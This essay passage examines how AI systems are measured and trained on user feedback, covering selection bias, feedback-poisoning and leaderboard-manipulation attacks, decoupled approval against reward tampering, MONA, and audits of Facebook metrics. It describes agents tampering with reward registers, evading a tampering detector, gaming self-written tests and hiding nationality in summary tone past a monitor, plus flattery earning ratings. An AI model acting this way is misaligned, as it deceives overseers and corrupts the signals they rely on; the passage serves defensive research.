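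Ratings from users who choose to respond can make a product look better or worse than it is. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, assume that they always make it look worse, since angry people have more reason to complain. They cite a deployed product where the raw rating was 34% and the corrected one 83%. The 83% is an estimate, apparently from an early version of their method that was off by 26 points in their later simulation. For Anthropic's Claude, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of ratings were thumbs-up in October 2024, and warns against comparing rates in this self-selected group with those in general traffic. True satisfaction could be higher or lower than 75.7%. The same study considers trends within the thumbs data informative, which is reasonable as long as the mix of people who answer stays the same. The thumbs-up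 rate would also rise if a new version drove unhappy users away before they rated anything.

### How the request changes the answers

The design of the form affects who replies. Frik and colleagues found that some products let people praise or criticise an answer on the website but only criticise it in the mobile app, and that others had no feedback form in their mobile version. A shift of users from computers to phones could change such a product's rating by itself. In the tests with eBay users, everyone noticed thumbs below the output, but some missed thumbs placed on top of an image. Some people with a problem they considered serious skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report it, so the worst failures may be missing from the thumbs data.

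A better interface can bring in more and better feedback. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface in which users can highlight passages, attach comments and compare versions side by side. Twenty people did one writing task with it and one with ChatGPT, and they gave more frequent and more detailed feedback in FeedbackGPT. They had agreed to spend at least 20 minutes on each task, so the result is weak evidence about people who would normally give up after two minutes.

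Helping users give feedback can easily weaken the separation between the measurement and the model being optimised. When a user has a vague complaint, FeedbackGPT opens a panel where the model that wrote the answer asks questions and helps put the complaint into words. That suits an interface meant to improve the next draft. But if those words also went into the model's reward, training could favour questions that talk users out of their complaints. A developer who wants this kind of help in a measurement form should use fixed text or a separate model.

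### Correcting for silence

Statistical correction for silence depends on assumptions about how people respond. Let satisfied users answer with probability $r_+$ and dissatisfied ones with probability $r_-$. In the random sample of 500, the developer observes

$$q\,r_+ = \frac{30}{500} = 0.06 \qquad (1-q)\,r_- = \frac{40}{500} = 0.08$$

These are two equations with three unknowns. A satisfaction rate of 60% fits them if 10% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users reply. A rate of 80% fits if 7.5% and 40% reply, and a rate of 43% fits if everyone is equally likely to reply.

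Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, took 20,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored, used the scores as a stand-in for the truth, and counted about 62% of the answers as good. They grouped the answers by topic and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating on a bad answer as on a good one. The raw average of the ratings was 26%. Weighting by each topic's response rate raised it only to 38%, because users still rated bad answers more often than good ones within each topic.

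Rough assumptions about the response rates improved the result. With about 7% of satisfied users assumed to reply, and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as likely to, the estimate rose to 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%. In 50 repetitions, each with newly drawn response behaviour, the range always contained the true value, but it was typically about 40 points wide. A range that wide would be useful to someone who had believed the 26%, but not to a developer choosing between two versions that differ by a point or two.

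The test was also favourable, because Morandi and Viswanathan had set their assumptions with the simulator in mind. When they simulated users whose replies did not depend on satisfaction, the corrected average was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the raw average.

They expect the assumed response rates to carry over from one version of a model to the next as long as the form stays the same. This is doubtful for a system trained on the ratings, because it may learn to change who replies. For example, an assistant that warmly thanks contented users and lets annoyed ones leave would change $r_+$ and $r_-$, but the developer would keep using the old values in the correction.

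Better evidence about the silent users has to be collected from them. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking the estimate against a small set of conversations that people have judged independently. A developer could also pick some silent users at random and send them reminders or offer them payment. If most of them answered, the range of possible values would narrow a great deal, though payment may change how people answer.

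### False answers from outside

All of this depends on users rating honestly. But anyone who can open an account can submit false ratings, and when feedback is sparse, it takes few of them to distort the result. If 30 hostile accounts add a thumbs-down to the 70 replies above, the rate falls from 43% to 30%. Weighting can make the damage worse, because a false rating from a group that the developer asked 1% of the time counts as a hundred conversations. Morandi and Viswanathan do not model hostile feedback and call resistance to it an open problem.

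When developers train a model on user ratings, an outsider can use those ratings to change what the model says, not just its score. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and reply with either a true statement or a false one, such as that an invented animal called a wag lives in Africa. Whenever the model gives the false statement, the attacker upvotes it. Training on those votes makes the model more likely to repeat the claim when someone else asks about wags.

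They simulated this by training Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of which were poisoned. Given a choice between a true and a false statement, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% after. The figure rose to 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the prompt. Guessing would produce about 50%, so the attack without the added question mainly destroyed the model's preference for the truth.

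Ordinary feedback did little to reduce the effect of poisoned feedback. In a test with fake financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while the clean ones concern other matters and don't counteract them. If so, having millions of honest users protects a model less than one might expect.

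The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 40% of 5,000 examples poisoned, it still gave its original answers about wags and the news. Poisoning 5,000 of 10,000 examples produced false answers only 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where the model wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions with the original 10% of 2,000 examples poisoned. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it a new fact. They tested small models, not commercial systems, whose safeguards may catch such votes. The experiment therefore shows that the attack is possible, but not how well it would work on a current assistant.

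An attacker may not need false votes to raise a model's ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies such an attack on LMArena, a public site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The attack finds the language in which a chosen model ranks highest against its rivals, then adds votes on prompts in that language. In the experiments, the added votes were copies of existing ones, up to 10,000, or about a tenth of the dataset. This is selective asking by an outsider, since each vote may be a fair judgement of the two answers while the collection favours one model. If someone later reuses the prompts to test new models, that test will favour similar models too.

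Separating the assistant from its measurement does not stop any of these attacks, because the votes come from valid accounts through the proper app and the log records them accurately. An independent sampler does make the attacks harder if the developer counts and trains on only requested ratings. If 5% of conversations are sampled, an attacker who wants 100 poisoned ratings needs about 2,000 conversations, which a script can generate. If the developer samples accounts instead and caps the ratings from each, the attacker needs about 20 accounts for every one that is invited to rate.

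Another defence is to filter the ratings, dropping examples in which the prompt dictated the answer. This would catch the coin-flip attack in its simplest form, though an attacker could disguise the instruction. Identity checks make false accounts harder to create, but they also discourage honest people who would rather not be identified, which adds to the non-response. An assistant that can browse the web and open accounts could in principle become one of these outside voters itself. The developer would then have to block its access to both the public sign-up page and the ratings database.

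## Separating the action that is rated from the action that is taken

The safeguards described so far try to keep a system from influencing its feedback, but any of them can fail. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) assume instead that the system can influence every channel through which people give it feedback. Their method, *decoupled approval*, changes the training so that, under certain conditions, tampering brings no benefit. The algorithm draws two actions independently. The system carries out one, and the developer collects a rating of the other.

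The method builds on the model that Kumar and colleagues apply to the personal assistant, where the user's feedback passes through a corruption function on its way to the assistant. The model's full name is a *corrupt-feedback Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning, and this version extends it:

$$\mu = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{K}, p_0, f, r, \gamma, c)$$

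The standard parts are the possible states of the world $\mathcal{S}$, the possible actions $\mathcal{A}$, the probability $p_0$ of each starting state, the probability $f$ of each next state after an action, the true reward $r$, and a discount $\gamma$ that sets the weight of later rewards. The additions are the queries $\mathcal{K}$ that the system can submit, the feedback $\mathcal{D}$ that people can give, and the corruption function $c$. The amount of corruption is the difference between the true feedback $D_{t+1}$ and the observed feedback $\tilde{D}_{t+1}$. The developer chooses the feedback function $\delta$, which gives the true feedback, so it is not part of the model.

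The true reward $r$ is used to evaluate the system, which normally never observes it. For the personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues base $r$ on the preferences the user had before any manipulation. If the assistant talks a user into liking its mistakes, the user's later praise therefore counts as corrupted, even though the user means it and the log records it correctly.

### How the algorithm works

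In decoupled approval, each query names an action, and the feedback $\delta(s,k)$ is the supervisor's approval of action $k$ in state $s$, taking its long-term consequences into account. Since the rating already covers those consequences, training doesn't need to add up later ratings. Optimisation can be *myopic*, favouring the action with the highest approval now, which amounts to setting $\gamma = 0$.

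The simplest version is a policy-gradient algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that increases the expected reward. Each round has five steps:

1. Observe the current state $s$.
2. Draw an action $a$ from the policy and, in a separate draw from the same policy, a query $k$.
3. Carry out $a$, which moves the world to a new state $s'$.
4. Receive the observed rating of $k$, which is $\tilde{d} = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$.
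5. Update the policy: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde{d}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$.

In the last line, $\pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses $k$ in state $s$, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction that makes $k$ more likely. The update moves the policy in that direction in proportion to the rating and a step size $\alpha$. If $k$ were equal to $a$, this would be an ordinary policy gradient trained on approval.

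Uesato and colleagues explain the idea through a slower procedure, in which the system describes each action to a supervisor and waits for a rating before acting. A proposal to tamper would receive an uncorrupted rating, because no tampering would have happened yet. Decoupled approval aims for a similar effect without making the system wait. Tampering may well corrupt the rating that arrives in the same step, but that rating is for an action drawn independently of the one taken.

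### Why an equal corruption cancels

Uesato and colleagues simulate a world with two actions, which I call Help and Tamper in the table below. Help has a true approval of 1. Tamper has a true approval of 0, but it adds 10 to any rating read in that step.

| Action carried out | Observed rating of Help | Observed rating of Tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |

Ordinary training rates only the action the policy has just taken, so it compares 1 for Help with 10 for Tamper, and the policy learns to tamper. Decoupled training uses all four combinations of action taken and action rated. If the policy tampers with probability $p$, the average rating is $1 + 10p$ for Help and $10p$ for Tamper. Help's average is 1 higher for every value of $p$, and would still be 1 higher if tampering added 1,000 to each rating instead of 10.

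The general proof is short. It assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every query, so that $c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}$, where the offset $c_{s'}$ may depend on the state but not on the query. The expected update, leaving out the step size, is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

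The last term splits into a product because $s'$ depends on $a$, which the algorithm drew independently of $k$. Its second factor is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The remaining update is the one that uncorrupted approval would have given. In ordinary training, $k$ and $a$ are the same action, so the offset depends on the query and the product doesn't split.

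The corruption cancels only on average. It still adds noise to individual ratings, so large corruptions slow learning. If the policy tampers half the time and tampering adds 10 to a rating, the added amount has a standard deviation of 5. It then takes about 200 ratings of each action before Help's lead of 1 equals two standard errors. If tampering adds 100, it takes about 20,000 ratings of each action.

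Independent draws can also become correlated when an algorithm combines ratings from different periods. Suppose one version of a policy tampers 90% of the time and the next version 10% of the time, and each receives 100 ratings. Within each version, Help's average rating is 1 point higher than Tamper's. But most ratings of Tamper come from the first version, when corruption was frequent, and most ratings of Help come from the second, so the pooled averages are 8.2 for Tamper and 2.8 for Help.

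Uesato and colleagues had this problem with a second algorithm, based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. They corrected for it by giving more weight to ratings that the policy was unlikely to request, much as inverse-probability weighting corrects an uneven sample of users. In the example, this brings the averages to 6 for Help and 5 for Tamper. They ran the two-action world 100 times from random starting values. With the correction, the algorithm favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction, and ordinary approval training did so in none. A developer who pools ratings from several releases would need the same correction, so they would need a record of how likely each release was to produce each rated response.

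### When tampering favours itself

The proof fails if tampering raises some ratings more than others. Suppose Tamper adds 10 only to ratings of Tamper, as might happen if the system persuades users to approve of what it has just done. Help's average rating is then always 1, while Tamper's is $10p$, so Tamper, the wrong action, has the higher average rating once $p$ exceeds 0.1.

Training pushes the policy away from that threshold in both directions. A policy that tampers 5% of the time receives an average of 0.5 for Tamper and 1 for Help, so it learns to tamper less. If it starts at 20%, it receives 2 for Tamper and 1 for Help, so it learns to tamper more. Stronger persuasion lowers the threshold, to 0.01 with a bonus of 100. The threshold is also 0.1 if tampering instead turns users against Help, subtracting 10 from its ratings and leaving those of Tamper unchanged, because the averages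 are then $1 - 10p$ for Help and 0 for Tamper.

Uesato and colleagues call these *self-aggrandizing actions* and say their assumption of equal corruption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect a guarantee might still hold if the system is unlikely enough to choose such an action at each step, but they don't prove it. The arithmetic above suggests the starting policy would matter a lot. A developer would want to remove persuasive habits before training, because decoupling may reinforce them if they are already common.

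Some unequal corruptions do less harm. User ratings often have a maximum, and a system that turns every thumbs-down into a thumbs-up cannot raise a rating that is already positive. If the true ratings are 1 for Help and 0 for Tamper, and tampering sets every rating to 1, their average ratings are 1 and $p$. Help still has the higher average, but the gap shrinks towards zero as tampering becomes more frequent.

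No algorithm can cope with every possible corruption. Uesato and colleagues cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and others to this effect, and give the example of a corruption that replaces all feedback with a constant. The same limit appears when two possible worlds are compared. In the first, users prefer Help and their ratings arrive unchanged. In the second, users prefer Tamper, but the corruption always swaps the two ratings. The system receives the same data in both worlds, so it must learn the same policy, which is wrong in one of them. Any guarantee therefore has to rest on an assumption about what the corruption can do, and the ratings alone cannot establish that assumption.

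### Tests in a simulated world

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulated world where Kumar and colleagues had put the feedback within the agent's reach. The agent moves through three-dimensional rooms and collects apples. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

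The agent reads its feedback from a *register*, a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. The agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every reading for the rest of the episode. Kumar and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. This definition doesn't distinguish a deliberate move from an accidental bump, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

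The baseline agent was trained on the true reward, without the registers. Another agent was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the corruptible reward. The approval agents, some with decoupling and some without, learned from a neural network that stood in for the human supervisor.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, not corruptible (baseline) | 6% | 14.8 |
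| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

Decoupling reduced tampering to the baseline rate with policy gradients, and halved it with Q-learning but left it above the baseline. Each figure for the approval agents is an average of two training runs. Their tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the reductions are probably real. The difference in return between the two policy-gradient agents is too small to mean much.

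The gap between ordinary and approval training is harder to interpret, because the approval came from a network that had already learned to play from the true reward. That network had no penalty for tampering, though, so it didn't simply train the agents to avoid the registers. The registers also don't exactly satisfy the assumption of equal corruption, which suggests that the method tolerates some departure from it.

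Without decoupling, the approval agents gathered apples until their route brought them next to a register, then picked it up. They did not seek registers out, because myopic training had removed the benefit of travelling to a place where they could tamper, but they still benefited from tampering once there. In a second task, where the supervisor penalised tampering, all the approval agents tampered in only 1–3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for agents given ordinary training.

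The obvious alternative is to penalise tampering when it is detected. The detector fired in 98% of episodes when the researchers tested it on a separate agent that tampered. But an agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of its episodes.

The method also worked in 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions each. The decoupled policy-gradient agent reached at least 80% of the supervisor's true return in all of them, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35%. The results in these worlds and the apple rooms show that the algorithm can learn despite corrupted feedback. However, none of the supervisors was a person, and an argument can change a person's judgement but not a measure such as the distance between blocks.

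### Who can rate an action nobody took

Decoupled approval requires much more of its raters than a thumbs-up button does. They have to judge an action the system has not taken, and foresee its consequences well enough that the action they rate highest at each step is also the best in the long run. Uesato and colleagues assume raters are this accurate, but acknowledge that untaken actions may be harder to judge because raters never see their consequences.

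This separation rules out much of the feedback developers now use. Users can't click on a video the recommender didn't show, or come back the next day because of an answer they never received. A developer could score unseen responses with a predictor like Meta's P[Love], but the predictor would have been trained on reactions to responses users saw, so any corruption in those records would carry over into its scores.

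This approach can also require too many ratings. The REALab agents trained for roughly 100 million steps with a rating at each one, which would take a person more than three years at one rating a second without stopping. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based systems that learned the Atari game Bowling and simple Minecraft levels with less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so a better learning method may need far less feedback. They also suggest asking about larger actions, because a person can more easily judge whether an assistant should book a certain flight than whether it should move the cursor to the left. But one large action can contain a sequence of tampering.

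Decoupling has a more basic problem in conversation, because a rater has to read a proposed reply to rate it, and reading a persuasive reply can itself change the rating. If Tamper is a reply that persuades whoever reads it to give 10, it receives 10 as a query whether or not the assistant sends it. The comparison is then 1 against 10 for any value of $p$, as in ordinary training. Decoupling works better for actions that affect the rating only when carried out, such as covering up the feedback form, because a rater can read a description of that action while the form is still visible.

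### Rating each step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) discuss a less demanding form of separation in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. *Outcome-based* feedback judges the final result of a series of actions, while *process-based* feedback judges each action by itself. For an assistant, process-based feedback means asking users to rate individual actions instead of their overall satisfaction.

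Suppose a plain answer earns a rating of 1. Another reply, which makes the user more dependent on the assistant, earns 0 but raises each of the next ten ratings by 0.5. If training aims to increase total satisfaction, it favours the second reply, which adds 5 in total. If training uses only each reply's own rating, it favours the plain answer. The user may still become more dependent for some other reason, but training on individual ratings doesn't reward the assistant for causing this.

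In their 2022 paper, Uesato and colleagues compared two language models on school mathematics, where people can check each step. One was trained to imitate worked solutions, and the other was trained only on whether its final answer was right. The two had similar rates of wrong final answers, 22.3% and 23.5%. But among solutions that reached the right answer, 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's contained a mistake in the reasoning. The size of this gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. When both raters had to find the mistake, the rates were about 5% for the first model and 8% for the second. When one rater was enough, they were about 18% and 32%.

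Feedback on the process also takes more work, because the worked solutions contain hundreds of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, while a final answer contains between one and four. Judging only the outcome may be better where a developer can check it reliably. User satisfaction is not a reliable check, because a manipulative step can help to produce a highly rated outcome. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so the authors expect the two kinds of feedback to differ more in other fields than in their experiment.

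Besides rating the steps separately, the developer has to stop later ratings from counting towards earlier actions. If the training algorithm adds the ratings together, the reply that creates dependence in the example will again receive 5 points from the ratings that follow.

### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study this second condition. MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for the sum of the current reward and all those expected later. MONA chooses it for

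$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to act with a long-term purpose, but the foresight comes from the overseer. A step that looks useless or harmful to the overseer earns nothing from a later success.

MONA doesn't sample the rated action separately from the action taken. Farquhar and colleagues aim to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent gets high reward from an undesirable strategy that needs at least two steps, which would not have earned that reward individually. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by misleading the person who gives the approval.

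The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code would pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on better, held-out tests. The MONA model earned less reward during training but did better on the held-out tests. The researchers had first prompted the model to program badly so that training would have something to improve, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

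In the second setting, a language model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model given ordinary training never mentioned nationality, but it described the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others and then used the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's decisions got much worse, while the MONA model's did not. The monitor's penalty had little effect on the result, because when the researchers once accidentally reversed it to reward mentions of nationality, the model given ordinary training still hid the information in the tone.

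The third setting is closest to tampering with a measurement. An agent has to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. Ordinary training with a long horizon taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, while MONA taught it to push in only one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from released data, that in a neural-network version of this experiment the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and the MONA agent in none.

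*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) offers modest support for the mechanism from a different kind of task. Training on final outcomes produced behaviour closest to planning over the whole task, while rewarding single steps produced behaviour closest to planning one step ahead.

### Approval that depends on results

The benefit disappears if approval depends on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the overseer's judgement in the loan task with a test. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and its score became the approval. This is related to decoupled approval, since the model in training no longer controlled the second step. But the model in training learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the summary, and this hidden strategy earned approval because the frozen copy picked up the nationality and scored well.

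They describe a range of ways for an overseer to decide how much to approve of an action. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help with a plan that the overseer could complete. In a less restrictive version, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the system continues acting. The overseer could also simulate the action's consequences. The least safe option is to wait for the real consequences, as return visits and end-of-month satisfaction surveys do, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

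This creates a conflict for developers who use ratings, because later ratings are often more accurate, as with advice on a tax form. A 2025 proposal that Farquhar and colleagues discuss would reduce flattery by showing raters a simulation of what follows from an answer. They object that this hindsight gives the system an incentive to arrange later events, and prefer to improve the rater's foresight. Which risk is greater probably depends on the product. A companion that talks to the same person every day has far more opportunities to arrange later events than a tool that answers isolated questions.

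Good foresight may be hard to supply. Heath replaced the perfect approval signal in the camera task with classifiers that had learned to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did what the designer wanted in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. An agent that rarely succeeds at anything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, whereas the original experiment used about a million, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might bring back the intended behaviour or the cheating.

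Systems trained with MONA also miss strategies that work for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. For this reason, they advised in January 2025 against using the method on the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead. That advice predates the breach of Hugging Face, and the method's benefits may now outweigh this drawback for agents with broad access to tools.

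For chat assistants, the more serious limitation is that gaming the reward often takes only one step. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a model trained on one reply at a time. Its score from the reward model kept rising while its performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, first improved and then fell. The model had learned habits such as asking several questions in one reply. Training over whole conversations gave similar results, so lengthening the horizon did not prevent the gaming.

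Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, because a reply that flatters the user can earn a high rating immediately. The REALab agents that learned from approval without decoupling tampered whenever their work brought them next to a register. A chat assistant is always in that position, because it delivers every reply to the person who will rate it.

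## Measurement by people outside the developer

Even when the measurement is separate from the AI system, the developer still controls it and also benefits from good results. Investors and advertisers look at engagement metrics, and managers use them to justify a release. A company can define a metric in a way that makes its results look better, stop publishing a figure that falls, or make an honest mistake that its employees have little reason to look for.

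People further from the developer have less to gain from the number, but they usually see less of what lies behind it:

| Who measures | Who controls the raw data | What they can check | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate team inside the company | The company | Records, code and unpublished results | Managers can overrule the team or keep its findings private |
| An auditor the company hires | The company, which opens its records to the auditor | Whatever the contract or the law puts in scope | The company pays, and the auditor visits only occasionally |
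| A researcher given platform data | The company, which supplies an extract | Whatever the extract contains | The researcher may not know how the company made the extract or what else it changed |
| A researcher who collects data from consenting users | The researcher | What those users saw, did and thought | Volunteers are few and unusual, and the company's code stays hidden |

### Facebook's average viewing time

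In September 2016 Facebook, the company now called Meta, admitted that it had overstated how long people watched videos. In its statement, Facebook explained that the metric should have been the total time spent watching a video divided by the number of people who played it. The company had divided by the number of views instead, and had reported the wrong figure for more than two years, according to Fortune (2016). Plays of less than three seconds did not count, as Bailey (2016), in *Facebook apologizes to advertisers for counting error*, reported. If $T$ is the total watching time, $N$ the number of people who played the video and $V$ the number of plays that lasted at least three seconds, then

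$$\text{correct average} = \frac{T}{N} \qquad \text{reported average} = \frac{T}{V}$$

The reported average is too high by a factor of $N/V$. Facebook told the advertising agency Publicis that the overstatement was 60% to 80%, according to Mumbrella's *Facebook admits it vastly overestimated video view lengths*. If each person played a video once, this means 38% to 44% of people left within three seconds.

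The wrong denominator can also put videos in the wrong order. Suppose 1,000 people start a video, 600 watch for 20 seconds and 400 leave after one second. The correct average is 12.4 seconds, but the reported average is 20.7. Of 1,000 people who start a second video, 100 watch for 30 seconds and 900 leave after one second. The correct average is 3.9 seconds, but the reported average is 39. A recommender trained on the reported figure would learn to promote the second video, even though 90% of the people who started it left after one second.

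Facebook's error appeared on a dashboard for advertisers and publishers. It did not affect what advertisers paid for each video spot, but analysts told Bailey that agencies may have used the figure to decide how much to spend on Facebook. Some journalists thought the choice of metric reasonable, including Scott Klein of the news organisation ProPublica, who wrote that leaving out views under three seconds seemed defensible (Fortune, 2016). An average for people who stay at least three seconds would be a sensible metric if the company labelled it as such and also left shorter views out of the total viewing time.

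Publicis responded by demanding third-party "tagging and verification", according to Streaming Media's *Facebook Measurement Mistake Overstates Video View Time*. With tagging, a measurement firm runs its own code alongside the video and records the viewing time separately. An outsider can then compare that record with the platform's. An auditor who only checks the platform's arithmetic still depends on the platform's records.

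Advertisers later sued, alleging that Facebook had waited more than a year before telling them about the error (Meyer, 2018, *Facebook Admitted That It Was Inflating Video Metrics*). If that is true, people inside the company could see the problem long before its customers could.

### Internal teams, auditors and embedded evaluators

An internal team is best placed to find an error like Facebook's because it can test the metric program on an invented log. To work as a check, it should report to someone whose pay and targets don't depend on the metric. But the company can still ignore the team, as OpenAI did when it released its April 2025 update despite some testers' doubts.

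A hired auditor can run the same test and has a reputation outside the company to protect. But an audit usually establishes whether a company followed a stated rule, and a company can follow its rule for calculating a metric and still measure the wrong thing. An auditor of Facebook's figure would have needed to check both that the program divided correctly and what advertisers understood by "average duration".

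Audits are also slow compared with the systems they cover. Frik and colleagues observe that cost and complexity prevent companies from auditing continuously, and see user feedback as the faster signal. If Cursor released a new version every five hours, an annual audit would cover about 1,750 versions, so the auditor would have to focus on the measurement process and the record of changes to it.

An *embedded evaluator*, an outsider who works inside the company with standing access to its systems, could follow those changes as they happen. The terms of access limit what the evaluator can establish. Someone testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks needs access to the model but not to the ratings log, so a company could host such evaluators for years without any outsider checking its user feedback. To check the feedback, an evaluator would need the raw events, the rule for choosing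 which users to ask, the metric code and the results of tests on versions the company decided not to release. The evaluator would also need the right to publish without the company's approval, because otherwise the arrangement would have the same weakness as an internal team.

### The 2020 election studies

Academics worked with Meta on a series of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Tech Policy Press lists four that appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one, Guess and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook users a reverse-chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while a comparison group kept Facebook's usual ranking algorithm. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. Guess and colleagues concluded that social media algorithms may not be the root cause of problems such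 as growing polarisation.

But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its usual algorithm during the experiment that autumn, and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. Meta intended these "break-glass" changes to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the vote.

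Random assignment still made the two groups comparable, but one of the feeds was partly an emergency version. The difference between the groups is therefore a poor guide to what Facebook's algorithm normally does.

To estimate how much this mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used another Meta dataset, which counted views of links to news sites. From the election until early March 2021, untrustworthy sites' share of those views was about 24% lower. They conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the original result.

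The size of the effect can be roughly estimated by setting the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed at 100, which makes the algorithmic feed's share 59.1. If the emergency changes had lowered that share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown $59.1/0.76 \approx 78$, 22% below the chronological feed. But only about 50 of the experiment's 90 days came after the election. If the changes applied only on those days, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 68, or 32% below. In both cases the algorithm still reduces untrustworthy content, but by less than the published 40.9%.

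The two studies measured different things, so these are not corrected results. Guess and colleagues counted all posts by users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to sites that raters had rated poorly for factual reporting. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of misinformation around the election may have exaggerated the later fall.

*Science* published the critique with an editorial and a response from the original authors, according to Courthouse News. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editorial accepted that Meta's emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions. In the original paper, Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat is fair, but readers could not have learned from it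 that the ranking system had changed partway through the experiment.

Guess and colleagues had preregistered their study, declaring its design in advance so that they could not adjust it to suit the results. Meta made no such declaration about its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues cite a congressional investigation and press reports as evidence of the emergency changes, but the exact timing and effects of most of them are still not public. If Meta had supplied a dated list of ranking changes with the data, the researchers could have analysed the weeks before the election separately.

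Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company which knows it is under study could adjust its algorithm to look better. They do not claim that Meta did this, and the emergency measures clearly had another purpose. The same problem arises when an assistant learns which users will rate it. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the check for a later period, because Facebook has not updated the link dataset since 2022.

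### Collecting data from users who consent

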